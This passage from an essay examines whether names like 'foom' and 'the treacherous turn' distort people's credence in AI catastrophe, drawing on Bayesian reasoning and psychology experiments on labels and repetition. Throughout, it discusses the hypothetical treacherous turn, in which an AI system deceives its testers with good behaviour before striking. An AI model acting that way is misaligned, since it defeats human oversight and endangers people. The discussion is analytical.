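A new possibility can also change how much old evidence counts for. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, gives an example in which you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you. An affair now looks less likely relative to a warm friendship, because you have an innocent explanation for what you saw. The idea of a treacherous turn has the opposite effect, because it supplies a sinister explanation for good behaviour. Someone reassured by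 an AI system's clean test record may reasonably find it less reassuring once she realises that a deceptive system would have one too.

Whether her total credence in catastrophe should rise also depends on what her earlier credence covered. Suppose her 10% covered catastrophe by any route, including routes she hadn't thought of. Then the treacherous turn is one of those routes, and she may only need to divide the 10% more finely. A proposition such as "something I haven't thought of" is called a catch-all. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson describes a wide consensus among philosophers that there is no good way to choose a probability for a catch-all, since by definition people know nothing specific about what it contains. De Canson argues that this is no reason to do without catch-alls, and that becoming aware of something is always a matter of drawing finer distinctions among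 possibilities. Karni and Vierø (2016) modelled people who expect to discover things that they can't yet imagine.

Pettigrew's own counterexample shows how names could distort probabilities. You know nothing about your friend Jan's politics, so you give 1/3 each to her being liberal, centrist or conservative. You then learn that liberals come in two varieties. Pettigrew thinks you might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, which raises the probability that she is liberal from 1/3 to 1/2. But someone who applied this to AI could start with 1/2 for a good outcome and 1/2 for a bad one, learn that the bad ones divide into foom, the treacherous turn and the sharp left turn, and arrive at 3/4 for a bad outcome. Anybody could raise that figure further by coining more names for disasters, or lower it by naming several kinds of success. Pettigrew's reasoning assumes you have no information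 about how common the options are, and it doesn't cover someone who knows that writers have named more outcomes on one side than on the other.

Pettigrew concludes that reason constrains people's response to awareness growth much less than their response to evidence. Even so, awareness growth is a poor defence of label effects. The description makes readers aware of a possibility, and a reader of Bostrom's story would have gained just as much if he had left the phenomenon unnamed. Awareness growth also happens only once per possibility, so it can't justify raising the probability again when someone hears the name for the tenth time.

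### Singling out one suspect

A person may think of one possibility and then ignore the others. In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky and Nesov describe police investigating a murder, with few or no clues, in a town of a million people. A detective proposes that they consider one resident, Mortimer Q. Snodgrass. If the detective has no reason to pick him, the chance that Snodgrass did it is still about one in a million. Raising that chance to even odds would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million, and the detective has skipped nearly all the work of finding it.

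The error gets worse when real evidence arrives. Suppose the wounds show that the murderer was left-handed, as Snodgrass and one in ten of his neighbours are. This raises the probability that he is guilty about tenfold, to about one in 100,000. But if the police had written only three names on the board and the other two suspects were right-handed, they might think they had solved the case.

Evidence that AI systems sometimes mislead their testers fits the early part of a treacherous turn. It also fits Goertzel's "sordid stumble", in which the lies become too hard to keep up, and presumably many other outcomes that have no name. Someone who has heard only of the treacherous turn may think the evidence supports that outcome alone. She should ask how much more probable the evidence is under a treacherous turn than under the alternatives, and to do that she has to think of some alternatives.

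Detectives seldom pick suspects at random, and likewise a proposed scenario is some evidence that the proposer has reasons. Soares, for example, published his. A reader can judge those reasons directly, and they might be good enough to change her estimate a lot. But she shouldn't treat a scenario as a leading candidate because it was the one she happened to hear about. Yudkowsky argued for foom and also helped to explain this error, but the example of Hyman's psychiatrists suggests that knowing about it may not be enough to avoid it.

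### Detailed stories and general outcomes

A detailed story can't be more probable than the general outcome it belongs to. A treacherous turn is one way an AI system could destroy humanity, but there are others. Under the *conjunction rule*, if one claim guarantees that another is true, the second is at least as probable as the first.

The probability of several things all happening is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose a reader gives 0.5 to people building an AI system far more capable than themselves, 0.4 to its goals conflicting with theirs if they do, 0.5 to its hiding the conflict in that case, and 0.5 to its then striking successfully. The probability of the whole story is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Adding a detail, such as a series of earlier accidents with driverless trucks, can only lower this number or leave it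 unchanged. Yet the details make the story easier to picture, and a name like "the treacherous turn" makes it easy to forget that the story has four steps.

Sceptics can misuse the same arithmetic by splitting any event into ten steps and giving each a probability of 0.7, which makes the event look only about 3% likely. Each step's probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps, and once seven or eight of them have happened, the rest may be almost certain. There may also be other routes to the same result, and their probabilities have to be added.

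Suppose a reader gives 5% to AI destroying humanity by any means and 8% to its doing so through a treacherous turn. The second figure shouldn't be higher than the first, but that rule doesn't determine which one is wrong. She may decide that the story made a treacherous turn seem too likely, and lower the 8%. Or she may decide that she had never considered how a catastrophe could happen, and raise the 5% to at least 8%. Raising it is legitimate, which is one reason why a higher estimate after unpacking, or listing specific ways a general possibility could happen, isn't always a mistake.

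### Testing a shift in credence

A change of mind is warranted if the person's reasons have a likelihood ratio equal to the new odds divided by the old odds. A rise from 10% to 12% needs a ratio of about 1.2, which weak evidence can provide, while a rise from 10% to 30% needs about 3.9.

A reader who has raised her probability for a named scenario should list what she has learned, writing out the scenario in full instead of using its name, and count each source once. Suppose she went from 5% to 25%, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 6.3. She has read one argument for the scenario and thinks an argument this good would be twice as likely to exist if the danger were real. She also assigns a ratio of 1.2 to the fact that experts who know the argument still use the term. Multiplied together, these ratios give 2.4, which justifies a credence of about 11%. If she can't find anything else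 she learned, the remaining 14 percentage points are unwarranted. Another reader might honestly give the argument a ratio of 5 instead of 2. The two readers would then disagree about the argument, which they can discuss without mentioning the name.

Someone who had never thought of the scenario has no old odds to divide by. She can instead imagine reading the same description without its name, in a list of rival possibilities described with equal care, and ask whether she would have given it the same probability.

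She can also check her reasoning in advance. If she can predict that the next mention of foom will make her more confident whatever it contains, she is making a mistake, because under Bayes' rule an observation can raise her credence only if some other result would have lowered it. A Stockholm University abstract for a talk by Stefánsson, based on joint work with Steele, extends a similar idea to awareness growth, arguing that rationality strictly limits how people can expect to respond when they foresee it. A reader who finds that every new scenario adds a few points to her total should therefore consider whether she had left too little room for dangers she hadn't thought of, or is counting the same danger again under another name.

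## Experiments on what a label adds to an explanation

Readers may not be able to tell how much a name has swayed them, but psychologists have measured the effects of labels in several experiments, mostly with explanations of odd behaviour and illness.

The experiments are based on an old joke. In Molière's comedy *Le Malade Imaginaire* (1673), an examiner asks a would-be doctor why opium makes people sleep, and he replies that it contains a "dormitive virtue". The answer seems circular, because a dormitive virtue is just the power to make people sleep. Some critics of psychiatry make the same complaint about diagnoses today. *Descriptive labels are not causes no matter how hard you try*, an article in Psychiatric Times, accepts that a diagnosis can be a useful description of symptoms but calls it a fallacy to explain the symptoms by the diagnosis. The label "headache", for example, doesn't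 explain anybody's headache in the way that a volcanic eruption explains the destruction of Pompeii.

The answer Molière's candidate gives may not be completely empty. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, point out that the scholars Molière was mocking believed that terms like "dormitive virtue" picked out real powers inside objects. On that reading, the candidate is making a small claim, which could be false, that people fall asleep because of something in the opium and not, for example, because they expect to.

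### Depathapy

Giffin and colleagues tested whether a name makes an explanation more satisfying when everything else stays the same. They used four syndromes that psychiatrists associate with particular cultures and that few Americans have heard of. One was latah, from Southeast Asia, in which a sudden shock makes a person scream, curse and mimic others. For each, they wrote a short story about somebody behaving strangely. In the latah story, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office because a colleague jokingly told him to.

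All the participants read that Randy did this because he has a tendency to imitate other people and obey their commands. For half of them, the explanation also called this tendency "Depathapy". The researchers had invented the word and used it for all four syndromes, so participants could learn nothing about the behaviour from it.

In the first experiment, 160 American adults rated how satisfying the explanation was, from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.40 with the name and 3.40 without it. The standard deviation was about 1.9, so the effect size (Cohen's d) was about 0.54, conventionally a medium effect.

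People who read the name were also more likely to think that others with the tendency would act as Randy did, and that they would do so themselves if they had it. They agreed more strongly that the tendency was biological and that everyone who had it shared the same cause and symptoms, and they blamed Randy less. But they were not significantly more likely to think that experts recognised the disorder or that a doctor had diagnosed him. This counts against the simplest explanation, that people deferred to what they took to be medical opinion.

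Giffin and colleagues propose that people take a name as a sign of a hidden cause, and like the explanation better because it seems to point to that cause. If so, the name should stop helping once everyone has been told there is a cause. Two more experiments, again with 160 people each, tested this. In the second, both groups read that Randy had a "condition" defined by the tendency, and only one group read its name. The name still helped, with averages of 4.39 and 3.58. In the third, both groups read that the condition *causes* the tendency. This time the name made no significant difference.

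The printed averages for the third experiment are 4.08 with the name and 3.74 without it, but the 3.74 is probably a misprint. The statistical tests in the same paper imply a figure of about 4.3, which would mean that people liked the unnamed explanation at least as much as the named one. People also found the unnamed explanation more satisfying when the researchers added the word "causes" (d = 0.41), although Randy's supposed condition was as mysterious as before.

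The paper ends by proposing the name "Explanatory Effect of a Label" for its finding, on the grounds that a name will make the explanation more satisfying to readers.

### A replication and a week's delay

In *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022) repeated the first experiment in Russian with 314 people, about twice as many as in the original. The table gives the original averages and shows which differences were statistically significant in each study.

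| Rating, from 1 to 7 | With the name | Without it | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is satisfying | 4.40 | 3.40 | yes | yes |
| The person deserves blame | 4.55 | 5.40 | yes | yes |
| Others with the tendency would act the same way | 5.31 | 4.29 | yes | yes |
| I would act the same way if I had it | 4.28 | 2.94 | yes | yes |
| The tendency is biological | 4.08 | 3.50 | yes | yes |
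| Those who have it share a common cause | 4.21 | 3.73 | yes | no |
| Those who have it share common symptoms | 4.71 | 4.11 | yes | no |
| The behaviour is stable over time | 5.57 | 5.55 | no | no |
| Experts recognise the disorder | 4.59 | 4.24 | no | not tested |

The effect on satisfaction is therefore fairly secure, but the evidence for why it happens is weaker. The most direct support for the hidden-cause account, people's greater belief in a common cause, did not replicate. It was also weak in the original, and with more than a dozen questions, one or two differences of that size could easily arise by chance. The third experiment still supports the account, because a stated cause had the same effect as a name.

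Aslanov and colleagues suggest instead that readers classify Randy's behaviour as an illness because it is odd and "Depathapy" sounds like a scientific name, and then apply what they already believe about illnesses. To test this, the researchers gave the stories to 133 psychology students and asked them a week later to write down what they remembered. In the group that had seen the name, 72% described the behaviour as an illness, compared with 25% of the others. Only 5 of the 68 students who had read "Depathapy" mentioned it, and some wrote "phobia" or "kleptomania" instead.

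The students then answered the same questions again from memory. Those who had read the name still blamed the person less, and were still much more likely to think that others with the tendency would act the same way. The difference in satisfaction was not significant after the delay, but the experiment was too small to show that it had disappeared. One clear benefit of the name was that students who read it recalled 37% of the facts in the story, compared with 27% for the others.

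It is doubtful that dropping a misleading name would undo its effects. Foroni and Rothbart (2012) showed people drawings of female body types, some of which shared a label. People judged figures with the same label to be more alike than figures with different ones. Removing the labels weakened this effect but did not eliminate it, and also challenging the labels' validity made no further difference. If names for AI catastrophes work the same way, a reader who has learned to group several scenarios under "foom" may keep grouping them after deciding the word is silly.

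The two accounts also make different predictions about the AI names. If any name suggests a hidden cause, a dull name would work as well as a vivid one, but if a name works by putting something into a familiar category, its effect depends on the category. "Treacherous turn" suggests a deliberate betrayal, which people know from history and fiction, while "foom" sounds like something catching fire. None of these studies compared names this way, and "Depathapy" sounds like a disease, so the results fit either account.

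### Names that everyone uses

Babak Hemmatian and Steven Sloman, cognitive scientists at Brown University, study whether people find an explanation better when it uses a name in common use, which they call an *entrenched* name. In *Explaining without Information*, they report that people rated explanations with unentrenched names as less comprehensive and less natural, even when the name was just another word for the thing being explained. The result held when groups of expert discoverers had coined the unentrenched names.

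Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman (2020), in *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, extended this to medical diagnoses. In one story, a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why a patient has unfounded worries about parasites, and one answers, "Because he has perreptophobia." In one version, the colleagues had found that mental health experts already accept this name. In the other, they had found no record of the condition and had made up the name. Both versions state that nothing else is known about perreptophobia, so the answer is equally uninformative in both. Participants still thought it answered the question better when experts already accepted the name.

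A second experiment used a story about people with an unusual fear of winds. Some participants read that the symptoms had occurred together by accident and had no shared cause. They accepted this, but still preferred the explanation with the widely used name, and the name's wide use made them more inclined to believe in a shared cause.

Hemmatian and colleagues also tested mental health professionals, who gave all the empty explanations low ratings but still rated those with commonly used names somewhat higher. The evidence for this difference is thin, because one at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the names had no effect (p = 0.039). The professionals' preference disappeared when the researchers drew attention to what the experiment varied, but laypeople's preference did not. Experts may therefore be able to correct for the effect once they notice it, though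 Hyman's psychiatrists apparently did not.

Hemmatian and colleagues explain the effect as a sensible habit that people apply too widely. Words in common use usually come with shared knowledge, so people learn to treat common use as a sign that somebody knows something about the thing named. A person who hears "diabetes", for example, can rightly assume that doctors know a great deal about it. The habit misleads people when a community uses a word heavily without having learned anything about the thing it stands for.

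Common use also distinguishes "foom" from an ordinary phrase for the same idea, so these experiments are relevant to claim (b), that familiarity feels like truth. They support only a similar claim, because participants had not seen "perreptophobia" repeatedly. Just learning that other people used the word was enough to make the explanation seem better. A newcomer to AI risk could be affected in the same way on her first day, as soon as she noticed that everyone in a discussion was using "foom".

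Who uses a label can also affect how people judge an explanation. In *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, Molnar and Sloman (2025) gave circular explanations to American Democrats and Republicans. Both groups rated an explanation as more informative if either party's supporters commonly used the name in it, but found it more persuasive if the name was common on their own side. Writers on AI risk aren't a political party, but outsiders often see them as a distinct group with its own vocabulary. Someone who distrusts that group may assume that "the sharp left turn" means something definite and still find it less convincing than a plain description.

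### Complete and incomplete explanations

A name seems to add most when the explanation is otherwise poor. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. One question was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. A circular explanation was only that crushing the candy can result in visible light. The jargon version added that "charged leptons collide". People found the jargon version more satisfying, by about 0.7 points, but no easier to understand.

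Complete explanations described every step, from the static electricity that crushing produces to the light that comes out. Adding jargon to these did not make them more satisfying, and replacing plain words with jargon made them less so. The researchers conclude that readers notice gaps in a circular explanation but assume that the jargon fills them. In two of the experiments the jargon was made up, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", and people still found the circular explanations more satisfying with it.

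This suggests that the AI names will have little effect on someone who reads a full argument. Soares's essay and Bostrom's story each set out steps that a reader can assess with or without a title. The names should matter more in a passing mention, such as "an AI like that would just foom", where the reader gets the name but not the steps. The jargon experiments support the critique's complaint about shorthand, at least for explanations.

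Cruz and Lombrozo also found that asking people to explain the phenomenon in their own words was a partial remedy. Satisfaction with the jargon explanations then fell by about 0.4 points, while satisfaction with the plain ones rose slightly. The researchers examined a subset of the explanations that people wrote after reading jargon, and only 22% contained any. Anyone unsure whether "foom" has misled them can try to write down how a foom would happen without using the word.

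### From explanations to predictions

These findings concern how good an explanation seems, whereas the critique is mainly about how probable people think an event is. Explaining why Randy took the painting differs from estimating whether he will take another, and neither is much like estimating whether an unprecedented kind of event will ever occur. Giffin and colleagues leave open whether names affect judgments of probability.

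A few of the experiments test whether a label changes predictions. Gelman and Heyman (1999), in *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers*, told 115 children aged five and seven about people with unusual habits, such as a girl called Rose who eats a lot of carrots. Half the children also heard a noun for each person, such as "carrot-eater", and the other half heard a description, such as that she eats carrots whenever she can. The children who heard the noun were more likely to think the person would still have the habit later, and would have it even if her parents did not encourage it. The noun therefore changed the children's predictions, but only about whether a person would continue a habit she already had.

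It is unclear whether adults reason in this way. Adults who read "Depathapy" were no more likely to expect the behaviour to last in the first experiment or the Russian replication, and only slightly more likely in the second experiment. How people use a word may also matter more than the word itself. *The role of generic language in the early development of social categorization* reports that toddlers learned a new social category from general statements about its members, but not from simple labels for the same people. The equivalent for AI would be a general statement such as "misaligned AIs take a treacherous turn". If that sentence changes a reader's mind, the cause may be its claim about misaligned AIs rather than the name "treacherous turn".

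In the Depathapy experiments, participants rated how likely other people with the tendency were to act as Randy did. This rating also resembles a forecast, and the name raised it more reliably than almost any other rating. But participants were told to assume that these people had the tendency, and weren't asked how many people have it, or whether any do. The AI equivalent would be asking how an AI system capable of a treacherous turn will behave, without asking how likely anyone is to build one.

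A name could still raise someone's overall credence in this way. If she gives a condition a probability of 0.3 and the outcome a probability of 0.5 given that condition, and the name leads her to raise the 0.5 to 0.6, her overall credence rises from 0.15 to 0.18. The experiments give no reason to think that a name would change the 0.3, and nobody has tested whether it would change the 0.5.

### Medical names and estimated frequency

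In one of these studies, people estimated how often medical conditions occur, and the more technical names lowered their estimates. Young, Norman and Humphreys (2008), in *The Role of Medical Language in Changing Public Perceptions of Illness*, asked 52 Canadian undergraduates about conditions that have both an everyday and a medical name, and showed each student one of the two names for each condition. Some of the medical names had only recently come into use, such as erectile dysfunction disorder for impotence and hyperhidrosis for excessive sweating.

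For these conditions, students who saw the medical name thought the condition more serious (4.95 on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.77 for the everyday name) and more like a real disease. They also thought it rarer, estimating on average that 68 out of 1,000 students their age were likely to have it in the next year, compared with 122 among those who saw the everyday name. Giving some students a full description did not significantly change these differences. For conditions whose medical names were already well established, such as heart attack (myocardial infarction), the pattern was roughly reversed, with the everyday name making the condition seem more serious and rarer.

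Dings, in *Beyond case vignettes*, similarly found that psychology students in Germany judged behaviours to be less common when they appeared with a diagnostic label. This may be because people expect serious diseases to be rare, so whatever makes a condition seem more serious also makes it seem less common. If the same holds for AI, a name like "the sharp left turn" might make the event seem more serious and less likely.

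A familiar name can also make a condition seem less real. In the three experiments of *Label matters*, participants read about a person with symptoms of depression. They were more likely to believe the person had an actual medical condition when a doctor had made a diagnosis, but only if the diagnosis did not include the word "depression". People use that word for ordinary sadness and for an illness, which may be why it made the diagnosis less convincing. "Foom" is much less familiar, but readers who see it mostly in jokes may take the scenario it names less seriously for a similar reason.

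### How far the results apply to AI

The experiments best support claim (a), that a name makes an event seem to be one definite kind of thing with one cause. People who read a name expected different cases to resemble one another more, and this effect was large, replicated and lasted a week. The evidence that they also assume a single cause is mixed. Even the stronger result might not transfer from diseases to AI catastrophes, because people already expect diseases to have underlying causes. Giffin and colleagues expect a weaker effect for tendencies that depend heavily on circumstances, and whether an AI system's abilities would suddenly take off presumably depends on circumstances such as its access to computing power.

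None of these experiments directly supports claim (c), that names raise credence in the event, and the two studies of frequency suggest the opposite. Those two studies are also a poor guide, because participants estimated how common excessive sweating is, and everybody knows that it exists. People may react differently to a name for something that may never happen.

The results are most likely to apply when somebody uses an AI name to explain an event that has already occurred. A commentator who says that an AI system misbehaved after testing because it was taking a treacherous turn is giving the same kind of explanation as the story gives for Randy's behaviour. Readers who find this more satisfying than "it behaved worse after testing" may count the incident as stronger evidence that AI systems plan betrayals. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader's credence in this is 10% and that she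 should give the incident a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Her credence would rise to about 12%, but if the better-sounding explanation led her to use a ratio of 2, it would rise to about 18%. No experiment has measured whether satisfaction with an explanation leads people to assign a higher likelihood ratio, but the Depathapy results make it plausible that a name could affect credence in this way.

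## Experiments on repetition, ease and imagination

The Depathapy experiments measured how good an explanation seemed, whereas other psychologists have measured belief. They repeat a statement, make its wording easier to read or ask people to picture an event, and then ask whether the statement is true or how likely the event is. These studies bear more directly on claims (b) and (c), that familiarity feels like truth and that names raise credence. Few of them varied a name, though, so their results may not apply to "foom".

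### The illusory truth procedure

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino published the first study of this kind, *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, in 1977. They gave college students 60 plausible statements about politics, sports and the arts that few of them would know to be true or false. One was that when a Malaysian man goes to jail for being drunk, his wife goes too. The students rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false, then did the same two and four weeks later with a mix of repeated and new statements. They grew more certain that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, while their ratings of the new statements stayed the same.

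Most researchers now use a shorter version, such as the one in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025). The statements were about products with invented brand names, such as a vitamin supplement made by "Blofensir". In the exposure phase, each participant read 60 statements one at a time, for at least five seconds each, and then did ten simple sums, which took about a minute. In the test phase, they rated 120 statements, the 60 old ones mixed with 60 new ones, from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). A computer chose at random which statements each person saw first, so the old statements were not inherently more believable than the new ones. The illusory truth effect is the difference between the average ratings of old and new statements. The 527 participants rated the old statements as truer,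 even those that had carried a bright red "Advertising" label.

The most common explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is *processing fluency*, meaning how easily something is read, recalled or understood. A sentence is easier to read the second time, and people take the ease as a sign of truth. The sign is often reliable, because a fact has one correct version and many possible wrong ones, so people tend to hear the correct one more often. Under the referential theory, a statement seems true when the reader's memory already connects its parts, and repetition strengthens the connections. The effect occurs even with nonsense such as "A ma is bigger than an omp", so repetition can make a sentence seem truer even when people don't know what its words mean.

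### The size of the effect

The best estimate of the size of the illusory truth effect comes from Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They combined 366 comparisons from 182 studies with 31,184 participants, and measured the effect with Hedges' g, which is the effect size d adjusted for small samples.

Ye and colleagues give a simple pooled estimate of 0.57 in their *Supplementary Information*. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if researchers often leave small studies with disappointing results unpublished. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues got 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which is conventionally considered a small effect.

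Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, had earlier combined 51 studies. They found an effect of about 0.50 when comparing repeated statements with new ones, and about 0.39 when comparing each person's first and second ratings of the same statement. Ye and colleagues used only the first kind of comparison, so the 0.50 should be compared with their uncorrected estimate of 0.57. Their corrected estimate is lower because of the correction, not because newer studies found a weaker effect. The correction is uncertain because it works less well when studies differ as much as these do.

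If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, an effect of 0.37 means that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The change in anyone's opinion may still be small. In the first experiment of *That's just like, your opinion, man* (Riesthuis and Woods, 2023), 181 Americans rated repeated statements 4.50 on average and new ones 4.31, on a scale from 1 to 7. If 1 stood for a credence of 0 and 7 for a credence of 1, this would be a rise from 0.55 to 0.58. People may not use the scale that way, but the conversion gives a rough idea of the size.

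These figures describe the effect of one earlier encounter, because Ye and colleagues left out studies that showed a statement several times before the test. In *The Effects of Repetition Frequency on the Illusory Truth Effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times. Truth ratings kept rising, but the largest increase came with the second encounter and later ones added less and less. The example of an imaginary reader who multiplied her odds by 1.2 every time she met a name therefore probably overstates the effect of later encounters.

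De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, tested 113 people in one experiment and 430 in another, each over five sessions spanning 33 days. The effect of repetition on judged truth ranged from practically absent in some people to large in others, and these differences were stable over time. An average rise of three points could therefore come from a larger rise in some people and almost none in others.

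### Implausible claims, opinions and delay

Many people find the idea of an AI takeover absurd when they first hear it, so it matters whether repetition works on claims that people already reject. Ye and colleagues note that it did not reliably raise belief in extremely implausible statements, such as that the Earth is a perfect square. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, argue that the rating scale hides the effect. Someone who is almost certain that a statement is false will tick "definitely false" both before and after a small increase in belief, while the same increase may move an undecided person from "more likely false" to "more likely true". Using a simulation and an experiment, they concluded that repetition raises belief at every level of plausibility. On this view, hearing about foom often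 would slightly raise the credence of a reader who starts at 1%, but by too little for a six-point scale to detect.

A forecast is also more like an opinion than a trivia fact. Arkes, Hackett and Boehm (1989), in *The generality of the relation between familiarity and judged validity*, concluded that repetition makes opinions seem truer too. Riesthuis and Woods point out that the statistical test behind this conclusion was not significant, although about 55 articles cite it as evidence for the effect. In two of their own three experiments, participants first sorted each statement as a fact or an opinion. Repetition then did not make opinions seem truer, such as that the refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s. In the first experiment, opinions had an average truth rating of 3.93 when repeated and 3.99 when new. Among opinions that participants had correctly identified as opinions,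 the repeated ones were rated lower, at 3.78.

In the third experiment, participants sorted the same kinds of statement by topic, such as sports or geography. Repeated opinions now scored slightly higher than new ones, averaging 4.79 against 4.67. The comparison between experiments is weaker than a randomized one, because different people took part in each. Still, how a reader first takes a claim seems to matter. Repetition may sway someone who skims "an AI will foom within ten years" as another post about AI, but not someone who takes it as one person's speculation.

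The effect can last for weeks. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.46 when the test followed immediately, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 after two days to a week, and 0.25 after more than a week. Most of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance after they adjusted for other features of the studies. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* tested the same 75 people after ten minutes and after a week, and found that repetition had less influence after a week. The longest delays in the literature are a few months. People who work on AI risk have been hearing some of these names for more than a decade, and it is unknown whether the effect of so many encounters grows, levels off or fades.

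### From repeated statements to repeated names

Because "foom" is not a statement, the critique also depends on the claim that familiarity with a name makes people more likely to believe statements that contain it.

There is some evidence for this step. Begg, Armour and Kerr (1985), in *On Believing What We Remember*, found that people rated new details as truer when they had met the topic before. For instance, someone who had read about hens' body temperature without seeing a figure would be more inclined to believe one given later. Bacon (1979), in *Credibility of Repeated Statements*, found that people rated statements as truer when they thought they had seen them before, whether or not they had. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2010), summing up later research in *Remembering Makes Evidence Compelling*, write that familiarity or fluency can produce the effect. More recently, *Illusory implications*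 reported that people who had read certain statements gave higher ratings to new statements that followed from them. However, all of these studies used topics or statements, and none measured belief in an event after repeating only its name.

The closest experiment to repeating a bare name tested judgments of fame. Jacoby and three colleagues (1989) had people read a list of made-up names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and told them that nobody on it was famous. People who were then asked to pick out the famous names from a set had little trouble, because they remembered the list. People asked a day later were more likely to call a name famous if it came from the list than if it was another unknown name, because the listed names still felt familiar but they had forgotten why.

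This resembles the critique's account of what happens to newcomers. A reader who meets "the sharp left turn" in several places and forgets where may conclude that it is well known, and she would be right, at least among people who write about AI. Concluding that it is real is a further step, which Jacoby's participants never had to take. Familiarity is relevant evidence of fame because fame depends on how many people have heard of somebody, but whether AI systems will make a sharp left turn doesn't depend on how many people have heard of the idea.

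If fluency causes the illusory truth effect, a familiar name should make any sentence containing it slightly easier to read and so slightly more believable. If connections between ideas cause it, reading the word "foom" alone should do little, because that connects foom with nothing else. Ye and colleagues describe work suggesting that the effect occurs only when repeated statements keep the same meaning, which favours the second explanation, but they caution that their review can't show which is correct.

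Even if the fluency account is right, the result doesn't clearly help the critique. A reader who finds "foom" easy to process should find "foom will happen this decade" more believable, but also "foom will never happen", and these effects should roughly cancel. The name would raise belief in the event only if people saw it mostly in sentences that treat the event as real or likely. In that case, the repeated assertions raise belief, and repeating a description without the name might do the same.

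This also suggests that a sceptic can use the name without much risk. Ye and colleagues analysed studies in which a phrase such as "it is unlikely that" introduced the statement during the exposure phase. Across ten comparisons, the average effect was 0.01, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.29. They also think that repeating a false claim to debunk it is less of a risk than people once feared. On this evidence, Hanson's posts against foom probably did not make the event more believable to people who read them as criticism.

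### Judging accuracy at the first encounter

The illusory truth effect largely disappears if people judge whether a statement is true when they first see it. In their second experiment, Bell and colleagues asked 519 new participants to do this and kept everything else the same. In the test phase, these people rated the old statements no truer than the new ones. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern across the literature. The effect averaged 0.47 when people had only read or heard the statements, 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task with them, and 0.10, with an interval that includes zero, when they had judged their truth. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, an article on news headlines, describes an earlier study in which the effect appeared after people rated how interesting statements were but not after they rated how truthful they were.

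Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a statement may store the verdict with it, and sometimes recall that verdict later instead of relying on how familiar the statement feels. In support of this, the "Advertising" label slightly lowered later ratings among people who had judged the statements, but had no significant effect among people who had only read them. Such memories fade. In an earlier study, the illusory truth effect returned when the test was delayed by a week, and Ye and colleagues report that protection against it seems to last about two days.

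Other remedies are less promising. Warning people that some of the statements might be false made no significant difference in the meta-analysis, where the average effect of repetition was 0.34 with a warning and 0.44 without one. It is also unwise for people to rely on their own sense of whether repetition has affected them. *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, by Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 463 participants underestimated how much repetition sways people's judgments, especially their own.

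To use the remedy on "foom", a reader has to turn the name into a claim she can judge. She might write, "If an AI system could improve its own design, it would become far more capable than all people within a year," and give that claim a probability on the day she first reads about foom. A written note won't fade after two days, and she can compare the probability with her credence a year later.

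### Names that are hard to pronounce

Fluency might also affect how dangerous a name sounds. In *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, Song and Schwarz (2009) asked students to rate how harmful fictitious food additives were, going only by their names. Students rated additives with hard-to-pronounce names, such as Hnegripitrom, as more harmful than ones with easy names, such as Magnalroxate. They also expected amusement-park rides with hard names to be more likely to make them sick, but more exciting. Song and Schwarz argued that things that are hard to process feel unfamiliar, and that people treat the unfamiliar as risky.

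If names that are easy to pronounce generally made things seem safer, "foom" should make an AI takeover sound safe. But the finding has not held up well. *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky* (Bahník and Vranka, 2017) reproduced the effect with the original additive names but not with newly invented ones. Song and Schwarz had used only a handful of names, so something else about those names, perhaps their resemblance to existing words, may have caused the effect.

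The failure is also a warning for experiments on AI names. An experimenter who found a difference between "the treacherous turn" and a plain description would have learned about only that name. Researchers would need to test many names and many descriptions to draw conclusions about names in general. Giffin and colleagues' study has the same problem, since they used the name "Depathapy" for every syndrome.

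### Imagining an event

A vivid name may lead people to picture the event, and picturing an event can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment conducted shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, in which some people were asked to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the result it had imagined was more likely than the other group did. A second experiment, about a college football team's season, gave similar results. Carroll attributed the effect to the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

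The participants learned nothing about the candidates by imagining one of them winning, so the shift in their expectations was unwarranted. Carroll assigned each person to imagine one of the election's two familiar outcomes. Readers of Bostrom's story, however, picture a disaster and are usually not asked to spend as long picturing an AI system that behaves well for good reasons.

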